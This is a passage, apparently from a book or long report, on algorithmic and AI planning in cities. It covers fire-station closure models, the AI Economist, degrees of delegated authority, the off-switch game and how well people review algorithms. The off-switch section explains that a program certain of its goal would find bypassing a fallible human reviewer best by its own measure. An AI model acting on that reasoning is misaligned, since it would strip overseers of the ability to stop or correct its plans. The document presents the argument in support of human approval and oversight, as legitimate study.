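The satisfaction score came from language models playing residents, developers and officials, who rated each plan. No real residents took part. The system used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, both to help choose the land uses and to play the raters. A plan could therefore score well because it had features the model tends to rate highly, even if the people of Madrid would dislike it.

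The name of a measure can mislead as much as a baseline. *Multi Objective Quantile Based Reinforcement Learning for Modern Urban Planning* (2025) simulates policymakers who protect farmland and woodland alongside investors who look for land to build on. Its "well-being" measure is the share of housing capacity that people occupy, so a city with a severe housing shortage would get a nearly perfect score.

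*CityPlanner* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests more places and more kinds of task. Its 5,670 planning problems, built from maps of Chinese cities, involve allocating land, adding roads or placing charging stations. The researchers kept a fifth of the problems out of training, so that success could not come from memorising a neighbourhood. A small language model reads the files for a problem, writes a plan, runs a scoring program on it and uses the feedback to revise it. The model practises drafting a plan and improving an existing one separately, because a full session is long and makes it hard to tell which step helped.

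Checking plans with software matters a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues asked a large general-purpose model for plans in text alone, at most 28 per cent of its plans met the constraints. All of CityPlanner's plans did. CityPlanner also got the best average score in eight of nine combinations of task and size. In land allocation, though, it barely beat search methods from 2000 or earlier, scoring 0.402 against 0.396 on small problems and 0.459 against 0.456 on medium ones, and it tied them to three decimal places on large ones. Scores varied far more than this between runs. On small road problems, a search method from 1995 scored 0.717 against CityPlanner's 0.609.

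Reinforcement learning with a graph network, the general approach of the Tsinghua planner, scored only 0.21 to 0.29 in land allocation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it had too little training data. The Tsinghua program was trained at length on the neighbourhood it was planning, whereas the programs in this test had to handle unfamiliar ones. A city considering a learned planner should therefore also run a conventional search that takes little computing on the same problem. No human planners took part in CityPlanner, so its results don't show how any of these methods compare with a planning office.

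### The AI Economist

All these programs treat residents as fixed points on a map, but people respond to a plan by moving house, changing jobs or looking for loopholes. Data about how they behaved under the old policy can therefore be a poor guide to how they'll behave under a new one, a problem economists call the Lucas critique.

The best-known attempt to address this concerns income tax. Stephan Zheng, Trott and colleagues at the software company Salesforce built a small simulated economy for *The AI Economist* (2020), in which the workers learn as well as the program that plans their taxes. The workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. Some earn more per house than others. All of them like money, though each extra coin matters less to them, and dislike effort. The planner program sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and the simulation shares the revenue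 equally among the workers. In the main version, the planner's score is equality multiplied by productivity, so a plan that lowers productivity by 10 per cent has to raise equality by about 11 per cent to keep the same score. How much weight to give each is a moral choice, like the weights in a clinic formula.

This is a two-level learning problem. Each worker learns how to do best under the current taxes, while the planner learns which taxes lead to the best score once the workers have adapted. Every change in the taxes makes the workers' habits out of date, and the planner can't judge a tax fairly while the workers are still learning how to respond to it. The researchers therefore let the workers practise first, phasing in the penalty for effort and then introducing taxes, which start out highly random. By the time the planner begins to learn in earnest, the workers respond reasonably to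 almost any tax schedule.

The 2020 paper reports that the learned taxes improved the product of equality and productivity by 16 per cent over the next best policy, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The learned taxes did well even though the workers had discovered how to avoid tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others, which moved income into brackets with lower rates.

The researchers then paid people online to play a version of the game. With human players, the learned taxes achieved about the same balance of equality and productivity as the Saez formula, and did better on a measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes. So the 16 per cent advantage in the simulation didn't carry over to people, even though the researchers still set the rules of the game. A real economy, with pensions and accountants, would differ from the simulation much more.

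A second paper with the same main title, by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), makes the comparison stricter. The Saez formula needs an estimate of how strongly people's earnings respond to taxes. The usual statistical method gives about 0.87 in the simulation, but the researchers tried many values and gave the formula the one that worked best, about 3. The learned taxes still did better, by 12 per cent with four workers and 8.6 per cent with ten. As a check, the researchers also tested the program in a simpler economy where the Saez formula is known to give the best answer, and the learned taxes were nearly the same as the formula's.

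In one setting, the learned schedule set the highest rates for middle incomes and the lowest for the brackets just above and below them. The researchers say such schedules can't be explained intuitively. A finance minister would have a hard time defending one in parliament. In 2020 the researchers declined to endorse the particular schedules, and in 2021 they wrote that the results "are not ready to be implemented as real-world policy".

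### New York's fire companies

New York tried model-based planning on a real city half a century earlier. Fire alarms had climbed steeply during the 1960s, and in 1968 the city's fire department began working with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its military studies. A year later, RAND and the city set up the New York City-Rand Institute. The analysts worked out how many engines to send to each kind of alarm and how to move fire companies temporarily when a big fire left a district without cover. When the city later needed to save money, the department used the models to help choose which companies to close. Closures began in 1972, and more followed in the fiscal crisis of 1975. Several of the closed companies served the South Bronx, one of the poorest and busiest parts of the city.

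The simplest of the models is a formula that Peter Kolesar and Edward Blum published in *Square Root Laws for Fire Engine Response Distances* (1973):

average distance = *k* × √(*A* / *n*)

*A* is the area of the district, *n* is the number of companies available to respond, and *k* is a constant that depends on the street pattern and how the stations are spread. The square root appears because each company covers an area of *A*/*n*, and the distance across an area grows with its square root. If stations are scattered at random and engines travel in straight lines, *k* is 0.5.

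In a district of 12 square kilometres with four fire stations, an engine travels an average of 0.5 × √(12/4), or about 0.87 kilometres. If one station closes, the average becomes 0.5 × √(12/3), or 1 kilometre. Closing a quarter of the stations therefore raises the average distance by only about 15 per cent. Travel time may rise even less. The RAND team timed real runs and found that time on short trips grew roughly with the square root of distance, because an engine spends much of a short trip speeding up and slowing down. On that basis, the average journey would take about 7 per cent longer.

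The formula is geometrically sound, and a fire chief can use it to check the effect of a closure by hand. But it can make a closure look milder than it is. If the other three stations stay where they are, the residents near them are no farther from a station than before. Suppose each station had served a quarter of the residents, at the same average distance. For the overall average to rise by 15 per cent, the average for the quarter who lost their station has to rise by about 62 per cent.

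The number of available companies matters even more. In a quiet district, almost every company is in its station when an alarm comes in. In a very busy one, two of the four might be out at any moment. If one company closes and the number of fires stays the same, two are still out on average, so the number available falls from two to one. The average distance then rises by about 41 per cent, a factor of √2. Kolesar and Blum wrote their law for available companies, so it covers this case. But according to the journalist Joe Flood in *The Fires* (2010), a model that the city used to choose closures assumed that companies were always free to respond, which was often false in the Bronx of the 1970s.

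### What the models left out

Flood also says the models wrongly treated traffic as having almost no effect on a fire engine's speed. He doubts the timings behind this because the firefighters who recorded them knew their own companies might be at stake.

The models' biggest omission was the damage that fires do. The analysts had no reliable way to calculate how many more deaths or how much more destruction an extra minute would cause, so they used response time and distance as proxies. This is defensible, and fire departments still do it. But stations often stood close together because the neighbourhood had so many fires, and with these proxies the models could favour closing one there because it added little to the distance.

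Flood reports that seven census tracts in the Bronx lost more than 97 per cent of their buildings to fire and abandonment during the 1970s. People still disagree about how much the closures contributed. In *A Plague on Your Houses* (1998), Deborah and Rodrick Wallace argue that the models were so poor that they served as scientific cover for withdrawing services from poor black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. In their account, fire spreads almost like a disease. A fire that burns longer ruins neighbouring flats, the tenants leave, and the empty building burns next. They also link the resulting displacement to the spread of AIDS and tuberculosis.

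Flood sees less bad intent. He blames weak data, the analysts' overconfidence and an ambitious fire chief, John O'Hagan, who wanted to modernise the department and had the analysts rerun results he disliked. Flood adds that when the models selected stations for closure in politically connected neighbourhoods, officials tended to keep them open. If he is right, the published method made the list of closures look scientific when officials had partly chosen it on other grounds.

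The modellers describe the project much more favourably. Walker, Chaiken and Ignall's *Fire Department Deployment Analysis* (1979) presents it as an example of how to do policy analysis well, and Linda Green and Kolesar call it a success for their field in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (2004). By their account, the analysts gave advice that chiefs could understand and test, and other cities later used the same tools.

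Fires were rising before the closures, which is partly why the city hired RAND, and landlords were abandoning buildings or burning them for the insurance money, so the claim that a formula burned down the Bronx is too strong. But the modellers' defence is also inadequate, because their tests could show that the formulas predicted distances well, but not that a neighbourhood with a fire every few hours would be about as safe with one company fewer. It probably wasn't, because the models were least accurate where companies were busiest. Nobody can say how many more buildings burned because of the closures, since the city made them in the middle of a crisis and had no plan for comparing the districts that lost companies with similar districts that didn't.

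### Checks a city can make

Back-testing is the cheapest check. The city gives the model data up to some past date and compares its predictions with what happened afterwards. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) does this for an extension of the AI Economist to the COVID-19 pandemic. In the simulation, American states choose how strict their restrictions are, and the federal government chooses how much money to pay residents. The researchers fitted the simulation to data up to November 2020 and checked it against data from December. When they ran it with the policies governments actually followed, it tracked deaths and unemployment fairly well until the end of April 2021.

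A fire department could test its model the same way against its dispatch records, including the times when companies were already out on other calls. If it has closed a station before, it can check whether the model would have predicted what followed. This last test is the most valuable, because a model can reproduce the past accurately and still be wrong about a plan unlike any the city has tried.

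The city should also change the model's assumptions and check whether the plan still performs better. Trott and colleagues made unemployment and infections respond more or less strongly to restrictions than their data suggested. The learned policies outperformed the real ones in most combinations, but lost their advantage when both responses were much stronger. A government therefore most needs to measure these two responses well.

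But adjusting numbers can't reveal a mistake in the model's structure. The pandemic simulation had only one variant of the virus, and nobody who had recovered could catch it again, so no setting of the two responses would have produced the reinfections that later variants caused. Changing the speed of fire engines by 10 per cent would not have shown New York that the engines might be out. To find such mistakes, analysts have to ask people who do the work what the model leaves out, then build a version that includes it.

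Cities should break average results down by neighbourhood. In the pandemic simulation, national welfare was 4.7 per cent higher under the learned policies, but only 33 of the 51 state-level governments (the 50 states and Washington, D.C.) came out ahead. One reason is that the federal government paid out about $35 billion on average under the learned policy, compared with $630 billion under the real one. The saving raised the national score, but the states received less money. A city council should see the results by district before it votes, with the busiest and poorest districts shown separately and the worst journey in each listed next to the average.

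If a plan passes these checks, the city can try a small, reversible part of it. Boston similarly removed only 50 school buses in the first year, although the program had found a way to remove 120. A fire department could take one company out of service for six months while keeping its building, engine and crew, and compare the district with a similar one that kept all its companies. The department should write down beforehand which results would bring the company back, because afterwards everyone will have a reason to interpret the numbers in their own favor.

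Some decisions can't be tested with a trial. A city can't build a hospital just to try it for six months, though a mobile clinic can show whether patients would come to a site. Small trials are also poor at detecting rare disasters. If a district normally has two fatal fires a year, a six-month trial would include one on average, and having none or two would reveal almost nothing about safety. The fire department would learn more from everyday calls, by measuring how long the first engine takes to arrive, how often the nearest company is already out and how far a fire has spread when the crew arrives.

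## Deciding how much authority to hand over

After its program passes testing, a fire department still has to decide what the program may do. The department could have it print a table of expected calls and leave everything else to the chief, or it could let the program move engines between stations while the chief is asleep.

### Six degrees of authority

The table shows six degrees of authority for a program that helps a city decide which fire stations to close.

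| Degree | What the program does | If no official responds |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Predicts the number of calls in each district | Nothing changes |
| List of options | Offers several sets of stations to close | Nothing changes |
| Recommendation | Names the set with the best score | Nothing changes |
| Action after approval | Prepares orders that take effect once an official accepts them | Nothing changes |
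| Action subject to veto | Issues orders that take effect in, say, 48 hours unless an official stops them | The stations close |
| Action alone | Issues orders that take effect at once | The stations close |

The biggest step on this scale is from approval to veto, because it changes what happens when an official is too busy to open the file. The plan is blocked if the orders need her approval, but goes ahead if she can only veto them.

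An official who receives a recommendation still has to write her own decision, and she may take two stations from the program's list and one from the union's. A request for approval looks similar, but it gives her a finished order and a button to approve it, so accepting the order is much less work than changing it.

A program can rank low on this scale and still have a lot of influence. New York's fire models of the 1970s only gave advice, but the city closed fire companies partly because of it. If the chief's rule is to close the station with the fewest expected calls, whoever produces the forecast in effect picks the station. A program that only lists options also influences the decision if it leaves out the best compromise.

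A council doesn't have to give the program the same degree of authority over every decision. It could let the program move a fire engine for one night without approval, require the chief's approval for any move longer than a week, and vote on closures itself. Limits like these are easy to write when the actions can be measured, for example in minutes, metres or money.

### What governments announced and what they handed over

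Honolulu uses a program called CivCheck to screen building permit applications. It compares each application with local codes, flags missing information and guides the applicant through corrections. Sequeira reports large improvements in *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting*, based on figures from the city and the vendor. Permits for one- and two-family homes went from an average of 3.4 rounds of review to 1.4, and applicants' average time in the process fell from 73 days to 32.5. Applications screened by CivCheck needed an average of 7.7 corrections, compared with 23.5 for the rest.

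These numbers probably overstate the program's effect. Honolulu overhauled its whole permitting system, including a new online platform, and applicants who used CivCheck may have been better prepared anyway. The Honolulu Civil Beat, a local news outlet, found that the median wait for a new building permit fell by 40 per cent to 2.5 months. This confirms that permitting got faster but doesn't show how much of the improvement came from CivCheck.

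CivCheck has less authority than a program that recommends decisions, because planners decide every permit without a recommendation from it. Honolulu's permitting director says it can't settle less clear-cut cases, such as a proposal that meets the rules on paper but sits on an unusual site. But it does have some power over which applications reach planners. In a pilot in Seattle, it was 87 per cent accurate at checking whether applications were complete. If it passes an incomplete application, the planner who opens the file will probably notice. If it wrongly flags a complete one, and the applicant has to satisfy the program before submitting, no planner sees the mistake, so a promise that people make all the final decisions doesn't protect that applicant. Seattle's officials thought the tool was promising but said the city wasn't ready to adopt it fully.

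Denver's council voted in March 2026 to spend about $4.6 million over five years on a similar platform, also meant to fix applications before review. About 37 per cent of applications there are accepted in the first round, and the city hopes to raise that to 80 per cent. Flor Alvidrez, the only councillor to vote against the contract, said architects and developers had told her that the software might not handle complex zoning codes and site conditions. All of this is casework, because people set the policy when they wrote the zoning code, and the software checks applications against it.

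In *Официальных полномочий нейросети не передавали* ("No official powers were transferred to the neural network"), a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that draws on Finland's Helsingin Sanomat, Levi describes how the mayor of Humppila, a Finnish municipality with just over 2,000 residents, uses AI. The council abolished the posts of administrative director and technical director to save about €150,000. The municipality made news because the mayor had supposedly replaced officials with AI, but other employees took over the technical director's duties and she took over the administrative director's. She uses AI agents to help with draft decisions, contracts and tender documents. The agents prepared the annexes to the municipality's administrative rules in a day, a job that she says could have taken months alongside her other work.

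The AI agents have no official powers. The mayor still prepares business for the municipal board, presents it there and is responsible for the risks of using AI. But the change could still increase the agents' influence. Before, a director could draft a contract and the mayor could review it without having worked on it. Now she drafts it with a machine's help and checks it herself, while doing a director's job as well as her own. The board could still catch a mistake after that, but it sees only what she presents.

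Albania's announcement went furthest. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented the AI procurement minister, Diella, to parliament, where many members shouted in protest. Enio Kaso, who helped build Diella, described more modest plans in WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025). The system would draft the terms of a tender, evaluate the criteria that bidders must meet and estimate a maximum price. Because a person would accept or reject each suggestion, Diella belongs on the scale with systems that make recommendations. Kaso said that person would always be responsible.

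Even so, recommendations at this stage can decide who wins the contract. A tender that requires ten years' experience of building tunnels may leave only one company able to bid, and the official who awards the contract then has no choice to make. Diella had more authority to act on its own as an assistant on the government's website, where it began, than it received as minister. Since April 2025, people have been able to ask it for a family or marriage certificate and receive one with a digital seal within seconds, which is too fast for an official to read each request. Issuing certificates this way is reasonable because the registry already contains the right answer.

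### Why a good machine would wait for approval

In these cases a person keeps the final say on the most important decisions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a mathematical argument for this arrangement. The paper is about whether a robot would let people turn it off, but the same argument applies to any program that can propose a plan to a person before carrying it out.

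The program in their game can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for a person to allow or stop it. Its only goal is to do what is good for that person, but it is unsure how good the plan is. The person knows how good it is, though she couldn't have written it all down as a formula beforehand.

Let *U* be the plan's value to her compared with doing nothing, so a harmful plan has a negative *U*. Acting at once is worth the average of *U*, weighted by the program's probabilities. If the program waits, a perfect reviewer approves the plan when *U* is above zero and stops it when *U* is below zero, so every harmful outcome becomes a zero. Waiting is therefore never worth less than acting, and is worth more whenever the plan might be harmful. It is also never worth less than switching off, because good plans still go ahead. The program should wait even if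 it is very confident, as long as it isn't certain.

*Note on beneficial AI and urban planning* applies the game to a city's plan. Suppose the plan's value follows a normal distribution with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 20, in whatever units the city uses. Acting at once is then worth 20 on average, but there is a 15.9 per cent chance that the plan does more harm than good. A perfect planner would stop the plan in those cases and approve it in the other 84.1 per cent, where it is worth 25.75 on average. Waiting for her decision is therefore worth 0.841 × 25.75, or about 21.7, which is about 8 per cent more than acting at once. (The note gets 21.61 because it rounds along the way.)

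The gain disappears if the program is certain of its goal. A program that treats average journey time as the whole value of a clinic plan learns nothing from a planner's refusal, and if it expects her to make mistakes, bypassing her is the best choice by that measure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore want designers to build in realistic uncertainty about the goal. They add that too much uncertainty makes a program ineffective, and that this problem grows with the number of options it has to choose from.

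Today's siting and timetable programs stop where their operators tell them to, without weighing whether to obey, so for a city the game is mostly a way to calculate the value of requiring approval. The council should also do this calculation itself, because the program may underestimate its own uncertainty. If it used a standard deviation of 5 instead of 20, it would calculate that waiting was worth practically nothing. A program that asks for help only when its estimated uncertainty is high won't ask when its answer is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low.

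### When the planner makes mistakes

No planner is perfect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models the problem with a person who makes the better choice with some fixed probability and the worse choice otherwise.

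Their formula, together with the numbers above, shows how good the planner has to be. The result is original arithmetic and not a finding of either paper. Suppose the planner errs with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Good plans contribute 21.67 to the average if she approves all of them, and bad plans take away 1.67 if she approves all of those. She approves a share 1 − *e* of the good ones and a share *e* of the bad ones:

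value of waiting = (1 − *e*) × 21.67 − *e* × 1.67 ≈ 21.7 − 23.3*e*

Acting immediately is worth 20, so waiting is better only if *e* is below about 7 per cent. A planner who is right nine times out of ten would leave the city slightly worse off, at 19.3, than having no planner.

The 7 per cent figure depends heavily on what the city assumes about the plan, so it is not a general rule. The table gives the results for other means and standard deviations.

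| Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of harm | Value with a perfect planner | Error rate at which approval stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 2% | 20.1 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 20 | 16% | 21.7 | 7% |
| 20 | 40 | 31% | 27.9 | 22% |
| 5 | 20 | 40% | 10.7 | 35% |

Approval is most useful when the city knows little about how the plan will turn out, or expects little from it. The estimated mean is often too high, because a program that searches thousands of plans for the best score tends to pick one whose score overstates its value. A city that sees an estimate of 20 may therefore be closer to the last row.

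The normal distribution also makes disasters very rare. Suppose the plan had a 1 per cent chance of doing 500 units of harm, and the rest of the distribution stayed the same. Acting at once would then be worth only 14.8, and seeking approval would be better as long as the planner erred less than about 24 per cent of the time.

Another assumption is that the planner is as likely to miss a catastrophe as a minor problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic reviewer, who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. To get a comparable figure, suppose the planner sees the plan's true value plus a random, normally distributed error, and approves the plan whenever the total is positive. With the original mean and standard deviation, she can be wrong about 16 per cent of the time before waiting for her decision is no longer worthwhile.

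The loss from wrongly refusing good plans is the biggest factor in the 7 per cent. In the game, a plan that the planner stops is worth zero forever, so refusing good plans does 13 times as much damage as approving bad ones at the same error rate. A planner who catches every harmful plan but refuses one good plan in ten leaves the city with 19.5, while one who never refuses a good plan but misses half the harmful ones leaves it with 20.8. A planner who approves everything leaves it with exactly 20, the same as the program on its own, but the city also has to pay her salary.

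But a planning office can usually send a plan back and look at it again next month. If the delay from a mistaken refusal loses only a tenth of the plan's value, approval is worthwhile until the planner is wrong about 43 per cent of the time. This is a good reason to let reviewers return a plan with questions, rather than only accept or reject it. Delay does more harm when decisions must be fast, such as changing traffic lights. If waiting for an answer causes a loss of more than 1.7 units, even a perfect planner isn't worth having.

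All of these figures depend on the assumption that the planner knows what is good for the city. The game has one person with one set of preferences, but a city's residents want different things. A planner who judges every plan correctly by her own preferences can still approve one that some residents have good reason to reject.

### How well people review machines

Lawmakers have mostly assumed that people review algorithms' decisions well. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 policies from around the world, including 23 passed or proposed laws. Twenty of the 41 policies, including Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

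Rules against solely automated decisions are easy to get around, since an official who clicks "accept" on every recommendation arguably satisfies them. Article 22 of the GDPR protects individuals by giving them rights over decisions that significantly affect them, so it would probably not stop a city from letting a program adopt a plan for fire stations, which is not a decision about any particular person.

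Green then reviews research on how people use automated advice and concludes that people cannot reliably provide the protection these policies promise. Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Sometimes people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, a fire chief might overlook a dangerous warehouse that the program had not flagged. At other times they follow advice they could have seen was wrong. London police checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. In Detroit, police arrested a man based solely on a match that was clearly wrong.

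Reviewers also overrule algorithms when they shouldn't. In several parts of the United States, judges receive a score that predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested or miss a court date. They often detain defendants despite advice to release them, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. People in laboratory studies were also generally bad at judging whether algorithmic advice was accurate, so they discounted good advice and relied on bad advice.

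A subtler failure is selective adherence, in which people follow a machine when it agrees with what they already believe and ignore it when it doesn't. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) cites an article by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) on this and automation bias in public-sector decisions. Selective adherence is hard to spot from outside. A chief who thinks one neighbourhood wastes the department's time might accept every cut there and query every cut elsewhere, and the mix would look like independent judgement.

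Some of the evidence is more encouraging. An evaluation of a tool that scores reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of its errors. Green also accepts that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, even though they are usually wrong when they depart from it. Studies that grade reviewers on predictive accuracy will also count some overrides as errors when the official had another aim, such as keeping a parent out of jail to look after a child.

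Green's examples come mainly from courts, policing and welfare, where one official decides one person's case. It isn't obvious how far they apply to policy design. A caseworker may see dozens of files in a day, which makes it tempting to trust the score. A council choosing fire stations has several months to consider one plan, and many residents are looking for its faults, so a mistake like Detroit's should be less likely. But caseworkers can learn from their results, while a planner who approves a clinic network may never find out whether the alternative would have been better, partly because the evidence may take years to appear.

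This also makes it hard for a city to measure its own *e*. For casework, it could give reviewers old files with known outcomes. If a reviewer judged 42 of them without a mistake, the city could be 95 per cent confident that her error rate was below 7 per cent. No city has 42 old clinic plans with known outcomes, so the best it can do is plant specific faults in test plans, such as a bridge that floods or a school counted twice, and see how many its planners find.

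### What makes approval real

Amsterdam is trying to work out what a reviewing official needs. Drimble's *Amsterdam maakt prototypes ambtenaar-in-the-loop* (2026) reports that the city has made prototypes of a "civil servant in the loop". The article says the usual phrase, "human in the loop", sounds good and is well received in the boardroom, and raises the question of what it means in a municipality's daily work.

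Another Amsterdam prototype shows how much depends on the answer. Dutch municipalities must merge their old zoning plans into a single digital plan by 2032, and Amsterdam has about 530 of them. Gemeente.nu's *AI helpt Amsterdam bij omzetten bestemmingsplannen* quotes an official's estimate that converting one takes around 1,300 hours, or about 689,000 hours for the whole city. Employees used to cut and paste the rules one by one into a spreadsheet. A program called Plangids now reads the old rules and suggests how to convert them into a standard set written by the city's lawyers. It stores good matches so staff can reuse them. The city has tried it on six fairly simple plans.

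Plangids only makes suggestions, so it is in the middle of the scale, but zoning rules apply to everyone in an area, and the program can reuse a stored match in other plans. If a tired lawyer accepts a conversion without noticing that it drops a limit on building height, the program may suggest the same conversion for the next forty plans as one the city has already approved. The first use of any match therefore deserves much more attention than later uses.

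A city will be tempted to cut review time first. If checking each of Amsterdam's conversions took a tenth of the old effort, the lawyers would still need nearly 69,000 hours. The program is meant to save lawyers' time, so managers will always have a reason to ask for faster checks. A city should decide how long a proper review takes before it calculates the savings, and assign enough people to do it. If it can't find them, it would do better to convert fewer plans at once than to have someone approve them unread.

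The reviewer also needs more than the program's summary. An average journey time and a map of the chosen sites are enough for her to approve a plan, but to refuse one sensibly she needs to see the plans that came close, which groups lose under each, and which constraints forced the result. She should know what data the program never had. It also helps if she writes down her own rough view before she opens the recommendation, because afterwards she can't tell what she would have thought. Under policies that call for meaningful oversight, reviewers are generally expected to understand how the system works. If they can't understand it, the city should give the system less authority.

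Many reviewers can refuse only in theory. A planner can't really reject the program's bus timetable on Friday if the new term starts on Monday and no other timetable exists. A city that wants real approval has to keep a workable alternative, often last year's plan, and must not make refusing harder than accepting. If refusing takes a four-page form and a meeting with the director while approving takes one click, the city has in effect chosen the result. The reviewer also needs enough rank to refuse. Kaso's assurance that responsibility stays with whoever accepts Diella's suggestion means little if that person is a junior clerk and the suggestion comes from a minister.

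Finally, the reviewer should record reasons for approvals as well as refusals. In most systems, staff have to explain a decision only when they depart from the advice, which suggests that agreeing needs no thought. A sentence or two is enough if it refers to the plan, such as "I checked the two longest journeys, and both have a direct bus." These reasons also help the city detect careless approvals. If one plan in six is harmful, as in the city example above, the chance of thirty good plans in a row is less than 1 per cent. If a reviewer approved thirty in a row, either the program would be much better than the city had assumed or nobody was checking the plans, and the city could tell which from the recorded reasons.

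These conditions cost money, and Green doubts that they would be enough. He warns that requiring human oversight can make a bad system look safe, and that it lets agencies and vendors shift the blame for the system's errors onto the official overseeing it. CivCheck's owner, for instance, says that the planner must vet the information properly if the program makes a mistake. Green would require the agency to justify in writing why the system suits the decision, with evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. The public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the system.

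His proposal fits city plans particularly well, because councils already hold public votes on them. It also requires the council to approve more specific rules than "keep a human in the loop", which settles very little. A council could vote that the program may move engines for up to one night without approval, that the deputy chief has two working days to approve anything longer, that last month's deployment stays in force if she refuses, and that every closure goes back to the council.

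## Giving residents a say and a right to object

Residents often know of faults in a program that even careful reviewers cannot see. A city can hear about these faults before it adopts the program, while residents can still influence the program's goals, and afterwards, when they can object to what it produces.

### What people accept

In early experiments, people's acceptance of a machine depended on the task. In *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee asked people online about workplace decisions made by either a manager or an algorithm. People thought the two were equally fair and trustworthy at assigning and scheduling work, which seemed to need mechanical skill. They trusted the algorithm less with hiring and evaluating staff, because they thought it lacked intuition.

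Similarly, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019) that people relied less on algorithms for tasks that seemed subjective, but that describing a task as more objective made them more willing to use one. The paper combined four online laboratory studies of more than 1,400 people with two field studies of more than 56,000.

People resisted machines most when the decisions were moral. Across nine studies in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray found that people disliked machines making such decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the results were good. They objected somewhat less when the machine only gave advice.

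None of these experiments involved a city plan. Residents could react quite differently to the same program depending on how the city presents it, since choosing a clinic site looks mechanical if officials talk about travel times and moral if they talk about who will travel farther.

*Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) reports an experiment with 572 people. Respondents tended to consider AI illegitimate as the sole decision-maker. They rated politicians working with AI about the same as politicians alone on the quality of the process and the results, but thought politicians alone gave citizens more say.

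More recent surveys also show that people distinguish between tasks. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). Seventy per cent said AI should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims, while 60 per cent said it should play none in deciding how to govern the country. A city's fire plan resembles both tasks in some ways. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people for *How Do People Feel About AI?* (2025). Eighty-eight per cent thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that risked serious harm.

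Even near-universal acceptance wouldn't make a program legitimate. Wang, Harper and Zhu found in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and that this affected their ratings more than being told it was badly biased against some groups. If a clinic plan shortens the journeys of 9,000 people and lengthens those of 1,000, a survey may well find that most people consider it fair, but the 1,000 will still want to know who had the right to make their journeys longer.

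Surveys can show what people fear and which parts of a plan need explaining, but they can't authorise the plan. A city could raise acceptance without improving anything, for example with a leaflet that makes the task sound more objective. Low acceptance doesn't cancel a council's authority either, since councils are allowed to raise unpopular taxes.

### Involving residents before adoption

Public bodies often involve residents too late. Mushkani cites research showing that they tend to do so after setting the objective, choosing the supplier and deciding how to evaluate the system. By then, residents can comment on the plan but can do little to change the formula behind it.

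Only 20 per cent of residents actively participate in smart city projects, and 51 per cent of public authorities have difficulty engaging local communities, according to UN-Habitat's *International guidelines on people centred smart cities* (2025). In *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023), civil servants in Amsterdam said that the "usual suspects" turn up and that low literacy keeps others away. The city sometimes pays participants, and it can also meet people at festivals and community centres. The Montréal project on inclusive streets also paid its participants, and recruited them through community organisations.

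The city chooses the members of a citizens' panel by lot instead of relying on volunteers. It pays them and gives them several days to question the engineers and the people who would lose from each plan. But a small panel drawn purely at random can leave groups out. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the city, a random panel of 30 will have no member from it about 21 per cent of the time. The city should therefore reserve places for the groups with the most to lose, such as people who live near a fire station that might close.

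The panel should compare actual plans, as officials did in San Francisco. For example, it could be asked whether it would add two minutes to most journeys to take six minutes off the longest ones. An analyst can turn the panel's answer into a weight, much as a machine can learn weights from votes. The panel should also explain its choice, because the council will have to defend it. The council should still take the final vote, because the panel is unelected.

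Residents who aren't on the panel need a way to try out the model. The drug company Eisai won similar access in an English court in 2008. The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advised the National Health Service on whether treatments were worth their cost, had used a spreadsheet model to assess drugs for Alzheimer's disease and had given Eisai a read-only copy. The Court of Appeal ruled that fairness required a version the company could run, so that it could alter the assumptions and see how the results changed.

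Most residents don't have analysts like Eisai's. They would get more from a web page where they could enter an address, see the journey to the nearest clinic under each leading plan, and change the weights with a slider. The page would also help well-funded groups. For example, a developer could try thousands of settings until one favoured its own land, then defend that setting as a matter of principle. The city can limit this by asking anyone who proposes different weights to show the effects on every district, not just their own.

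### Keeping disagreement visible

When officials combine residents' views after a consultation, an average can hide important disagreements. If half of a street's residents rate it 5 out of 5 for safety and the other half rate it 1, the average is 3, the same as for a street that everyone rates 3. Better lighting might be enough on the second street, but on the first the city needs to find out why half the residents feel unsafe.

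Mushkani built a model from residents' ratings of Montréal streets. For each street, it predicts an overall score and a score for each of six groups of residents on four criteria, making 28 scores in all. The separate group scores make differences between groups visible, but Mushkani acknowledges that they can hide differences within a group.

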